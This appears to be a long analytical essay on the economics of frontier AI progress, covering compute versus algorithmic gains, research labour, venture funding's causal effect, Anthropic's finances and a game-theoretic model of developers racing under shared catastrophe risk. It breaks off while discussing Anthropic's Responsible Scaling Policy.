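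Matching an existing model's performance is easier than reaching it first, partly because a developer can train on a stronger model's output, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities for 3% of its training compute, but it required the original to be trained first. Newer models may also have been trained on more of the test questions. Using the 20-fold rate for frontier models would reduce compute's share to 35%, but it would attribute to algorithms savings that exist only because another developer paid for a larger run.

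Controlled experiments give lower figures. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data improved compute efficiency 12.0-fold over the period, while newer model designs and training methods improved it 3.7-fold. The newest data and methods together improved it about 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over six years, well below the 44-fold that comes from multiplying the separate gains.

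These experiments used at most 10^19 FLOP and fairly easy tests, and they left out post-training and synthetic data. Patel and Han add that model research may have mattered more for making very large runs possible than for saving compute in small ones.

The importance of data also makes "algorithmic progress" a misleading name for everything that compute doesn't explain, as Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. Better data costs money too. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it, and that one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion.

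The table applies the same fivefold growth in training compute to each estimate.

| Source of the estimate | Algorithmic progress a year | Compute's share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small experiments | 1.57-fold | 78% |
| Ho and others' 2024 paper | 3-fold | 59% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 47% |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 41% |

The estimates cover different periods and kinds of training, so averaging them would not give a better answer.

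### Some algorithms pay off only at scale

This accounting treats compute and algorithms as separate, but some algorithms save more compute as training runs grow. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by comparing the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design it replaced after 2017.

One study began with ablation experiments, which remove or replace one part of a model to measure what it contributes. Most of the changes tested saved less than half the compute. Together, the tested changes, including the switch from LSTMs, made training 7.9 times more efficient at small scale. Multiplying their separate effects would have predicted a gain of 21.7 times.

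Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew from about eightfold at an easy loss target to 29-fold at a harder one. Replacing the Transformer's newer components with early ones barely changed how its loss fell with compute, so those improvements seem to help about equally at every size tested.

Extrapolated to the size of training runs in 2023, the estimated total gain since 2012 is a factor of 3,360. The switch to Transformers contributes a factor of 352. Balancing model size and data according to the Chinchilla law, instead of an earlier rule, contributes a further factor of 3.7. Together, these changes account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

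Developers needed few new ideas to get much of this gain. Once they had the Transformer, its advantage over the LSTM grew with each larger training run. In Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, growth in compute alone raises a modern Transformer's measured efficiency by about 63% a year when the baseline is an LSTM, but not at all when the baseline is an ordinary Transformer.

If that 63% belongs with compute rather than algorithms, compute's share rises:

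(ln 5 + ln 1.63) ÷ (ln 5 + ln 3) ≈ 77%

With sixfold algorithmic progress, the share rises from 47% to 62%. This adjustment is rough because the largest models in the experiments had only 29 million parameters and the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude. The researchers also acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might scale better. The study stops in 2023, before reasoning models.

Developers also need compute to find out which ideas work. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review and small tests from which a University of Chicago team concluded that the most important advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Small tests can also miss ideas that work at large scale. Reasoning training,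 for example, would probably have looked useless on a model as weak as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

Growth accounting leaves out this experimental compute, even though most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments. A discovery made with a billion dollars of experiments counts entirely as algorithmic progress, so the 47% and 59% figures probably understate what money contributes.

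### Better models from smaller runs

GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it scores 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale, compared with GPT-4.5's 2.09. OpenAI had previously increased training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation. At that rate, GPT-5 would have used about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

Epoch AI attributes the smaller run mainly to the high returns on post-training and to competition. Using the new post-training methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have needed more experiments and more training tasks, and OpenAI was under pressure to release a model soon.

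Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so the company probably used more total compute, including experiments, to develop GPT-5 than to develop GPT-4.5.

Other developers also improved their models without much larger runs. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. One of them, OpenAI's o3, scores 0.91 higher than GPT-4. Tripling compute with unchanged methods would add about 0.18, a fifth of that gain. The rest came from better methods and data and from o3's longer answers. The fivefold annual growth is in the compute of the largest training runs, which did not always produce the best models.

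Even before reasoning models, Lohn (2023) argued in *Scaling AI*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that larger budgets bring sharply diminishing returns. He measured performance by the share of AI-written programs that pass their tests.

| Computing budget | Programs that pass | Programs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 65% | 35% |
| $100 million | 75% | 25% |
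| $1 billion, projected | 80% | 20% |
| $1 trillion, projected | 90% | 10% |

The last step raises the cost a thousandfold but adds only ten percentage points. By 2023, models had beaten these projections because users had found better ways to apply the models. Lohn took this as evidence that people can achieve more through ingenuity than through a larger budget.

His figures fit a scaling law quite well. Each tenfold increase in spending after the first $100 million removes about a fifth of the remaining failures. A test score can't exceed 100%, so it has to flatten as the model improves, even if the improvement remains valuable.

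The value of that improvement depends on how the AI is used. Fogelson and colleagues compare an engineer who checks an AI agent's work every few hours with one who wants it to work alone for as long as possible. The first engineer gains little from further improvement once most attempts succeed. But if an agent has to write ten programs in a row without a mistake, and its errors are independent, raising the success rate per program from 80% to 90% raises the chance of finishing from 11% to 35%.

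Lohn also saw early signs that growth in training compute was slowing. In November 2026, Epoch AI still estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown fivefold a year on average since 2020. Developers had kept spending more despite diminishing returns, though these had made post-training and inference more attractive to spend on.

### Can researchers replace compute?

If researchers could easily do without experiments, a developer short of compute could hire more people, or use AI systems as researchers, and keep up its pace. Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a constant-elasticity production function:

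Y = [sK^ρ + (1 − s)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, K is experimental compute and L is research labour. The weight s sets how much compute matters, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists often state this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). If ρ is below zero, adding researchers alone cannot raise the pace of progress above a certain ceiling.

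The table shows what more labour achieves with the same compute, if compute and labour have equal weight.

| ρ | σ | Ten times the labour | A thousand times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 times the pace | 4.9 times | 5.7 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | None |

The dispute hardly matters for a modest increase in staff, but it matters greatly if AI systems supply thousands of times more research labour, which could lead to rapid self-improvement without new chips.

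Researchers at Epoch AI used a σ of 0.7, taken from a study of American manufacturing, to argue that compute would soon stop such an acceleration. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, replies that manufacturing is a poor guide. Manufacturing studies observe small changes in the ratio of labour to capital and don't cover workers who become smarter or think faster. Laboratories can also reorganise their work to use abundant labour, by designing better experiments or stopping unpromising ones early. Forethought puts ρ most likely between −0.2 and 0, equivalent to a σ between about 0.83 and 1.

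Forethought also argues that research depends on the number of experiments, which can rise without new chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability.

Sceptics answer that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, and better algorithms don't increase the number they can run. Forethought responds that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the supply of compute, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow. Gundlach and colleagues' results weaken that response. If much of the measured progress came from using the Transformer at larger scale, that progress could have continued even while a shortage of large experiments slowed new discoveries.

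*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies shifted their spending towards it. Treating compute itself as the input gives a σ of 2.58, which would mean that compute and labour replace each other easily. But the cost of an experiment near the size of the largest models rose faster than wages. Treating the number of those experiments as the input gives a σ of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that labour can't replace those experiments at all.

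The data are too weak to decide between the two results. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the ratio they use to count near-frontier experiments, so the input they study in their second estimate doesn't really vary.

A later model, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), distinguishes AI that makes research labour cheaper from AI that can take over more research tasks. It leaves experimental compute to future work.

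The two sides disagree less in their forecasts than in their arguments. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute will grow 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. The Epoch AI article on software progress doubts such an acceleration but still gives a similar one about a 15% chance.

### Money spent on researchers

For a developer today, hiring researchers and buying compute probably each make the other more productive. In the table's examples, ten times the researchers with the same compute gives about two and a half to three times the pace of progress, while ten times as much of both gives ten times the pace, before any losses from duplicated work or from ideas becoming harder to find.

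Buying compute also makes each researcher more valuable. The value of one more researcher relative to one more unit of compute is proportional to (K ÷ L)^(1 − ρ). If a developer gets ten times the compute and keeps the same staff, this relative value rises tenfold when ρ is 0 and 25-fold when ρ is −0.4. A developer with huge computing contracts therefore has good reason to pay very well for people who can choose the right experiments.

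Researchers' skill may matter more than their number. Forethought cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a laboratory were as good as its best one. Their median guess was six times, a larger speedup than hiring ten times as many average researchers would bring, but eight guesses are weak evidence. Very few people are that good, and when one developer hires them from another, it may speed up its own work without much effect on the field as a whole.

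AI agents that can do research let a developer turn spending on chips into research labour. Whitfill and Wu's model adds these AI researchers to the human workforce, and calculates their number by dividing the available inference compute, adjusted for algorithmic progress, by the amount each one needs. However, chips that are running AI researchers are unavailable for experiments.

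## Does funding speed up progress, or does progress attract funding?

Funding, compute and model capability have risen together since 2020. The funding may have caused the progress, or investors may have funded companies that were already making progress. Either explanation would produce the same upward trends.

Anthropic's history shows both effects. Through most of 2025, it relied on investors to pay for its compute. Epoch AI reports that the company's revenue run rate then jumped from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and approached $45 billion by May. Investors put in another $65 billion that month, responding to the success of models that earlier investors had helped pay for.

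Investors fund companies they expect to make progress, so funding that comes before a breakthrough didn't necessarily cause it. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. That money may have made ChatGPT possible, or Microsoft may have picked a company that would have found the money elsewhere.

New technologies can also set off a rush of start-ups without venture capital. *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing* (Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2021) reviews research on 46 products, including penicillin, lasers and television, that companies brought to market before a formal venture capital industry existed. Many start-ups entered each of these markets and many later left, because at first nobody knew which version of the product customers would want.

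Sometimes the technology clearly came before the funding. When cloud computing arrived in 2006, start-ups could rent small amounts of computing power instead of buying computers in advance. Investors could then test an idea cheaply, and they funded many more young companies.

### Separating cause from effect

Suppose progress (P) depends partly on funding (F), and funding depends partly on progress:

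P = aF + u

F = bP + v

Here *a* is the effect of funding on progress, which is the number of interest, and *b* is how strongly investors respond to progress. Everything else that affects progress, such as a good idea, goes into *u*. Everything else that affects funding, such as interest rates, goes into *v*. If *u* and *v* are unrelated, a simple comparison of funding and progress gives this slope instead of *a*:

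slope = (a × variance of v + b × variance of u) ÷ (variance of v + b² × variance of u)

If funding had no effect on progress (*a* = 0), *b* were 1 and the two variances were equal, the slope would still be 0.5. An analyst would wrongly conclude that each extra unit of funding brought half a unit of progress.

Economists get around this by looking for something that changes funding and has no other connection with progress. They call it an instrument, and it gives the effect directly:

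a = change in progress due to the instrument ÷ change in funding due to the instrument

For example, if a new tax rule raises funding by 10 units and progress then rises by 2 units more than it otherwise would have, *a* is 0.2.

Good instruments are hard to find in frontier AI, and the stock-market fall of 5 November 2026 shows why. The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* reports that investors feared Democratic gains in the US midterm elections would bring more scrutiny of data-centre construction. The election result had little to do with the quality of AI models, which makes the fall a candidate. But new construction rules could delay data centres even for well-funded developers, so a later slowdown in AI wouldn't necessarily be due to lost funding.

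Interest rates have a different weakness. A rise in rates reaches every developer at once, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison.

### The pension rule of 1979

Venture capital as a whole offers a better test. In 1979 the US government clarified that pension fund managers could consider diversification when judging whether an investment was prudent. Pension funds could then put a small part of their money into risky venture funds. The change increased the supply of venture capital for reasons that had little to do with the inventions of the time.

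*Assessing the Contribution of Venture Capital to Innovation* (Kortum and Lerner, 2000) used this change to study patents in 20 American industries over three decades. The study also compared patents with R&D spending, since a promising technology should attract both R&D spending and venture capital. Patenting rose significantly in industries that received more venture capital. Venture capital averaged less than 3% of R&D spending between 1983 and 1992, but the study's estimates suggest it may have accounted for 8% of industrial innovations.

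These figures also give a rough comparison per dollar. If there are $3 of venture capital for every $100 of R&D, and venture capital accounts for 8 of every 100 innovations:

(8 ÷ 3) ÷ (92 ÷ 100) ≈ 2.9

A dollar of venture capital therefore produced about three times as many patents as a dollar of corporate R&D. SSTI, an American innovation-policy organisation, quotes the same ratio from the paper. Part of the difference may be that start-ups patent inventions a large company would not bother to protect, because a patent helps a young company convince investors that it has something valuable.

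In *Venture Capital and Industrial 'Innovation'* (2008), Masako Ueda and Masayuki Hirukawa tested whether the result held for other measures of innovation. They found that the effect on patents became even stronger in the late 1990s, but found no significant effect on total factor productivity, which measures how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour, equipment and materials.

They did find that venture capital raised output per worker, according to a column on VoxEU, where economists summarise their research. One explanation is that the money bought workers more equipment without making the industry more efficient overall. The column also cites a study of Taiwan and another of several countries, which both found that venture capital raised productivity growth, so the weak result may be specific to the United States.

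In *Venture Capital and Innovation*, Hirukawa and Ueda (2011) later examined whether productivity growth or venture investment came first in American manufacturing up to 2001. They used a Granger test, which checks whether past values of one series help to predict another. Faster productivity growth often came before a rise in venture investment, as it would if progress attracted funding.

Hirukawa and Ueda found much less evidence that funding came first. Start-ups' first funding rounds were associated with higher productivity growth two years later, but productivity growth and patenting tended to be lower a year after investment rose. They suggest that plentiful money may make managers overconfident, that investment booms may end in slumps, or that investors may encourage companies to sell existing inventions instead of working on new ones. When they measured innovation by patents alone,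 they found no evidence that either funding or innovation came first.

This is good evidence that investors respond to progress, but weaker evidence that funding has no effect, because a start-up may need many years to change the productivity of a whole industry. Unlike the pension rule, a Granger test also can't separate funding that rose for outside reasons from funding that rose because investors saw an opportunity.

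### What investors fund when money is plentiful

Extra money can also change which companies investors choose. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, studied 12,285 American start-ups that received their first early-stage investment between 1985 and 2004, and followed them until the end of 2010. They compared quarters when investors funded unusually many start-ups with quieter quarters.

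| | Busy quarters | Quiet quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups funded per quarter | 213 | 95 |
| Average first investment | $5.9 million | $4.3 million |
| Failed by the end of 2010 | 32% | 18% |
| Went public | 10% | 13% |
| Average value at listing, before the new money | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents filed within three years of first funding | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent within three years | 8.4 | 5.5 |

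The last three rows cover only companies that went public.

Successful start-ups were worth more if they had been funded in busy quarters, which suggests that investors were taking bigger risks on more original companies. If investors had simply become careless, the start-ups they funded should have failed more often and been worth less when they succeeded.

The pattern holds when Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compare similar companies that went public in the same year. Moving from a fairly quiet quarter (the 25th percentile) to a fairly busy one (the 75th) raises the chance of failure from 20% to 35% and the value of a company that goes public by $54 million.

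The table also allows a rough estimate of what the extra money produced. A typical busy quarter led to about 21 companies that later went public, with 138 early patents between them, compared with about 12 companies and 67 patents for a quiet quarter. First investments totalled about $1.26 billion in the busy quarter and $410 million in the quiet one, so about three times the money came with twice the patents. Citations to those patents also roughly tripled, so the extra money looks more productive if citations measure an invention's importance. This calculation multiplies averages and leaves out the patents of companies that never went public.

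Busy quarters may have had better ideas to fund. To separate the effect of funding from the quality of ideas, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used an instrument, the money leveraged buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier. These funds buy established companies, largely with borrowed money. Pension funds and universities often decide how much to put into private companies as a whole, so buyout and venture funds tend to receive more money at the same time. Buyout fundraising should have little connection with what inventors are working on two years later.

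The estimated effects were larger with the instrumental variable than in the simple comparison. The same investors also backed riskier companies when money was plentiful than when it was scarce. Only experienced investors clearly had bigger successes as a result.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf acknowledge that whatever raises buyout fundraising, such as low interest rates, might also make venture investors more willing to take risks two years later. The instrument would then overstate the effect of extra money alone, though the cause would still be financial conditions and not a new technology.

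Janeway and colleagues describe other studies that separate the effects of funding from those of opportunity. In one, after the crash of 2000, investors who had put a lot of money into internet companies were more likely to stop funding companies in unrelated fields such as biotechnology. The biotechnology companies lost funding because of their investors' other holdings.

Another study, of more than 4,000 start-ups between 1987 and 1995, found that doubling the money committed to venture funds raised start-up valuations by 7% to 20%. Valuations rose much less than the money did, so most of the extra money probably paid for more or larger deals.

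### From ordinary start-ups to frontier developers

These studies make it likely that funding has some effect of its own on innovation, but they are little help in estimating the size of that effect in frontier AI. The companies that went public in Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's sample had raised an average of $44 million beforehand. Anthropic had raised $141 billion, about 3,200 times as much, by the time it filed to sell shares, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

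Early-stage venture investors put small sums into many untested companies and stop funding those that disappoint, but most of the new money in frontier AI goes to two companies with successful products, which use much of it to buy more compute. The finding that plentiful money encourages risky experiments therefore applies better to small laboratories trying unproven methods than to these two companies.

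Those laboratories may not benefit from the boom. Janeway and colleagues cite research which found that after investors began putting very large sums into mature private companies in 2014, fewer start-ups received early-stage funding. The fall was greatest in the industries that attracted the most late-stage money. If a few investors control most of the capital and prefer big deals, early investors have reason to back the same few companies. In *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation*, Lerner and Nanda (2020) raise similar concerns that only a few investors decide which technologies get money and that only a few technologies suit venture capital.

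Patents are a poor measure of AI progress. A developer can improve a model by training it with ten times the compute, without inventing anything it could patent. Economists would need to measure model capability instead, and they would have only a handful of frontier developers to study, rather than thousands of start-ups.

The chip shortage would also distort a comparison between a well-funded developer and a poorly funded one. Part of the richer developer's advantage is compute that others would have used, so the comparison would overestimate how much faster the whole field would move with more funding.

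### Capital, compute and results

Comparing the developers directly shows how closely results follow resources, though it is no substitute for an instrumental variable. The capital figures below are rough totals of each start-up's funding up to September 2025. The compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, and the last column describes the position in May 2026.

| Developer | Capital | Compute (H100e) | Position in May 2026 |
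|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About $60 billion | 1.7 million | One of the two leaders in coding agents |
| Anthropic | About $30 billion | Over 1 million | The other leader, with the fastest revenue growth |
| xAI | About $20 billion | 600,000–700,000 | Renting its first large data centre to Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind | Mainly Google's own cash | Probably under half of Google's 4 million | Behind the two leaders in coding agents |
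| Meta's AI laboratory | Mainly Meta's own cash | Perhaps half of Meta's 2.3 million | Spending heavily to catch up |

Among the three start-ups, compute closely tracks capital. OpenAI had about 28,000 H100e for each billion dollars raised, while Anthropic and xAI each had a little over 30,000. The similarity is partly coincidental, because xAI owns most of its chips, while the other two mostly rent theirs and paid part of their bills from revenue. Still, the three companies rank in the same order by capital and by compute.

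Results follow compute much less closely. Anthropic had substantially less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, yet its revenue grew faster in the following months. Revenue is only a rough guide to model quality, but businesses that pay per use can switch suppliers when another model works better.

xAI shows how quickly money can buy hardware. By the end of 2025 its two data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, held about 550,000 H100e. A few months later it agreed to rent all of the first one, Colossus 1, to Anthropic. The simplest explanation is that the chips were worth more to Anthropic, which had more demand than it could serve, than to xAI. But xAI was also planning to expand its second site to about 1.4 million H100e, so it may have been renting out older equipment to help pay for newer chips. The deal is weak evidence about the quality of xAI's research.

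A lack of money is a weaker explanation for Meta's position. Meta owned about 10% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented, but it had fallen behind before it released its Muse models. One reason is that Meta used much of its compute for other purposes. Outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 about half went to systems that choose posts and ads for Facebook and Instagram.

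Late in 2025 Meta made frontier AI a higher priority. Mark Zuckerberg offered leading researchers enormous pay packages, personally delivered soup to some of them, and promised them "industry-leading levels of compute". His efforts suggest that he thought Meta was at least as short of researchers as of chips.

A company's total wealth may not indicate how much compute its AI researchers receive. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but roughly half of that went to Google Cloud, which serves outside customers as well as businesses using Google's own models. Google DeepMind shared the rest with search, advertising and other services, so Epoch AI could not tell whether DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI.

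Google and Meta have mostly been able to build without asking investors for money, which partly protects their research from changes in the market. That protection is weakening at Meta, which was trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares in autumn 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

Five companies are too few to estimate the effect of capital. The best-funded ones may have attracted money because investors already expected them to do well. The comparison does suggest that large amounts of compute are needed to lead, since every developer in the table had at least several hundred thousand H100e, but that much compute did not guarantee a leading model.

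### Can a developer keep up for less?

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models for others to download and run, seems to challenge the idea that staying near the frontier takes enormous capital. According to a US congressional report, it had received $420 million from its parent, a hedge fund, as of April 2025. OpenAI had raised more than a hundred times as much by that autumn. The DeepSeek figure may not include equipment the parent already owned.

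Open models such as DeepSeek's are not far behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the lag was about four months. If effective compute at the frontier grows 15- to 30-fold a year, as the estimates of training compute and algorithmic progress imply, four months of growth amounts to a factor of 2.5 to 3.1:

15^(1/3) ≈ 2.5

30^(1/3) ≈ 3.1

If capability depends only on effective compute, a developer four months behind would therefore have about a third to two-fifths of the leaders' effective compute. This gap is far smaller than the gap in capital.

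Followers can close much of the gap because the leaders have already paid for the expensive experiments. Once OpenAI had shown that reasoning models work, other developers knew which approach to try. They can read published research, study released models and train their own on the leaders' output. They also save money by waiting, because chips and training methods improve.

DeepSeek's budget is evidence of what it costs to follow a well-funded leader, but not of how fast DeepSeek would have advanced if OpenAI and Google had spent less. If the leaders slowed down and the followers kept improving until they overtook them, that would be good evidence that the followers could advance without the leaders' spending. The followers' lag isn't enough to show that they depend on that spending, since they could be behind simply because they have less compute.

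### What Anthropic's customers now pay for

Anthropic's accounts show the balance between money from investors and money from customers changing within a single year. The table covers the first nine months of each year, using figures from CIOL (2026). Operating costs are revenue plus the operating loss.

| January–September | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.55 billion | $33.24 billion |
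| Operating costs | $7.77 billion | $34.50 billion |
| Operating loss | $5.22 billion | $1.26 billion |
| Share of costs covered by revenue | 33% | 96% |

To cover its costs from revenue alone in 2025, Anthropic would have had to cut them by about two-thirds, which would have meant far less research. In 2026, a cut of about 4% would have been enough. Customers now pay for nearly all of Anthropic's work, including the research and training for its next models.

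A much larger loss appeared in headlines. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion, up from $25.1 billion a year earlier. About $94.3 billion of it came from convertible notes and similar instruments. Such notes can become shares, so their value rises with the company's. Accounting rules treat the increase as a loss, although Anthropic pays no cash. The loss grew largely because investors thought Anthropic was worth more.

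Anthropic's progress towards covering its own costs has not been smooth. It made its first operating profit, of nearly $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026, but still lost $693 million over the first half, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026). Subtracting that first-half loss from the nine-month loss leaves an operating loss of about $570 million in the third quarter.

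Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. The blogger thezvi attributes this partly to customers' dislike of some new Claude models and to strong competition from OpenAI. If he is right, a relative setback in model quality quickly reduced the money available for compute. Some investors also lowered their valuation of the company from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in the week after Anthropic shared some financial details with them. Both the slower growth and the lower valuations are what one would expect if progress attracts funding.

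Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, so it had used only a net $10 billion or so since it was founded in 2021. That money covered the years when Anthropic was developing Claude and had few paying customers. Without it, Anthropic might have had no revenue to pay for its research in 2026.

The other $131 billion supports future capacity. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion over a year, but it has about $70 billion of compute and infrastructure commitments due in the year to September 2027, as well as staff and other bills to pay. The cash would cover a shortfall.

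Anthropic told investors that it had underestimated how much compute it would need, and that the resulting shortage affected both the development and the release of its products, CIOL reports. This is some of the most direct evidence that more spending would have sped up its work. The spending would have had to come a year or more earlier, because by 2026 Anthropic had the money and was waiting for capacity.

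OpenAI, by contrast, still needs investors to help pay for the compute it uses now.

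## Do investors push AI companies to move faster?

Investors can affect the pace of AI development without funding more compute. A developer with a fixed number of chips still decides how many to use for research, when to start training its next model and how long to test it before release. Investors who bought shares at a high price expect fast growth, and a well-funded rival may win customers while a cautious developer waits. Long computing contracts add to the pressure to move quickly, because the developer owes rent whether or not a new model is earning money.

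Executives rarely say that they rushed an AI model to please shareholders, so most of the evidence is indirect. It consists of an economic model of how such a race could work, the terms on which companies raise money, and what Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026.

### A race with a shared danger

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models a race between three frontier developers. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Reaching the end earlier improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize worth three times as much as the rest of its business. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys the value of all three.

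Each developer divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research always gets 5%. The developer chooses a fixed share for capability research, and customers get the rest. Capability, *F*, then rises from 0 to 1 over the race:

growth in capability per month = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

Here *x* is the share of compute used for capability research and *K* is the developer's total compute, which doubles every six months. The term φ(F) grows tenfold over the race, because better models help more with research. Gan sets ε at one half, so quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace.

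If the developers use half their compute for capability research, the race takes 18 months. Cutting that share to a quarter adds only about four months, partly because total compute keeps growing, so a slower developer has more of it in the later stages.

The danger comes from both using capable models and training new ones whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research reduces both dangers over time, so a slower developer knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, though it also spends longer at that level.

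A developer accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes enough danger. Gan derives the minimum reduction for developers that follow a common rule and for developers that race:

common rule: r

racing: N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of developers, and *r* is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later. κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With Gan's values (N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5), the minimum, measured in cumulative hazard (the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the race), is 0.25% under a common rule and about 8.3% in a race, 33 times as high.

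Developers in a race demand more compute for two reasons. Each considers only a third of the risk it adds by moving faster, because its rivals would bear the rest of the loss. Each can also take the prize from its rivals by finishing first, even though finishing earlier doesn't make the prize larger.

| Case | Compute used for capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
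| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, with no advantage from arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three developers following a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

An investor who funds a fourth developer can therefore speed up the other three without owning shares in them. This result depends on Gan's assumption that developers share a fixed total danger. If each new developer adds its own danger instead, developers may use less compute for research as their number grows, but the overall risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

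A developer that slows down alone reduces the chance of catastrophe by only about a quarter as much as the common rule does. If one of the three developers cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%.

### What the model assumes

Gan assumed that racing developers would use half of their compute for capability research, then chose the value of κ that produced this result. The speed of the three-way race therefore comes from that assumption, not from evidence about competition. The model shows how strong competition would have to be to explain that speed, but not whether it is that strong. The assumed share is at least plausible, since Anthropic spent roughly two-thirds of its compute budget on research, training and internal use in the first half of 2026.

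The 75% chance of catastrophe comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the chance at 5% to 10%, though he argues that the risk in a full-speed race should be higher than these general estimates. If the chance is below about 11.8%, no value of κ makes developers choose the assumed speed.

The starting risk also affects how much of the danger Gan can attribute to the contest for the prize. When the starting risk is 75%, removing the contest before the other cause closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule, while removing it afterward closes 39%, for an average of 65%. When the starting risk is 25%, the average is 44%.

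Investors don't appear in the model. Compute grows at the same rate whatever a developer does, so a slow developer never loses its funding. Developers owe no rent, and sales to customers don't count towards their payoff. Leaving out sales probably explains why research falls almost to zero in some of the results. A real company would lose customers if its AI models stopped improving. But sales could also lead a company to do less research, especially one like Anthropic that has more demand than it can serve.

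One way to add investors to Gan's model is to raise the discount rate, *r*. Gan uses 0.25% a month, or about 3% a year, but investors in a risky company usually want a higher return. If they required 15% a year, *r* would be 1.25% a month and the racing minimum would rise from about 8.3% to 11.3%. In Gan's calculations, 10.6% is enough to push research to its 95% ceiling, so impatient investors could have the same effect as a fourth competitor.

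Alternatively, κ could be lowered until developers again chose 50%. Discounting and the danger to rivals that developers don't count would then account for 3.75 percentage points of the minimum instead of 0.75, and the contest for the prize would account for the rest. A fast race could therefore come from strong rivalry with patient investors or from weaker rivalry with impatient ones, and an observer couldn't tell which from its speed alone.

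### Funding with deadlines

Investors can also put their demands in a contract. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but said the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI, which was controlled by a non-profit, did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI completed its restructuring that October. The condition gave OpenAI a strong reason to meet a deadline, but the deadline was for changing its legal form, not for developing its models.

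Amazon's conditional $35 billion investment in OpenAI is closer to a reward for speed, because OpenAI would receive the money if it reached a technological milestone. But OpenAI would also receive it by going public, which doesn't require a better model, and it has enough cash that it doesn't need to rush to do either.

Rivalry has more clearly affected how OpenAI trains its models. Epoch AI attributed GPT-5's relatively small training run partly to pressure to release a model soon. Investors had helped create that pressure by funding OpenAI's competitors.

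### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out the safeguards the company would need as its models became more dangerous. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes it as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards fell behind. One critic of the company says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast".

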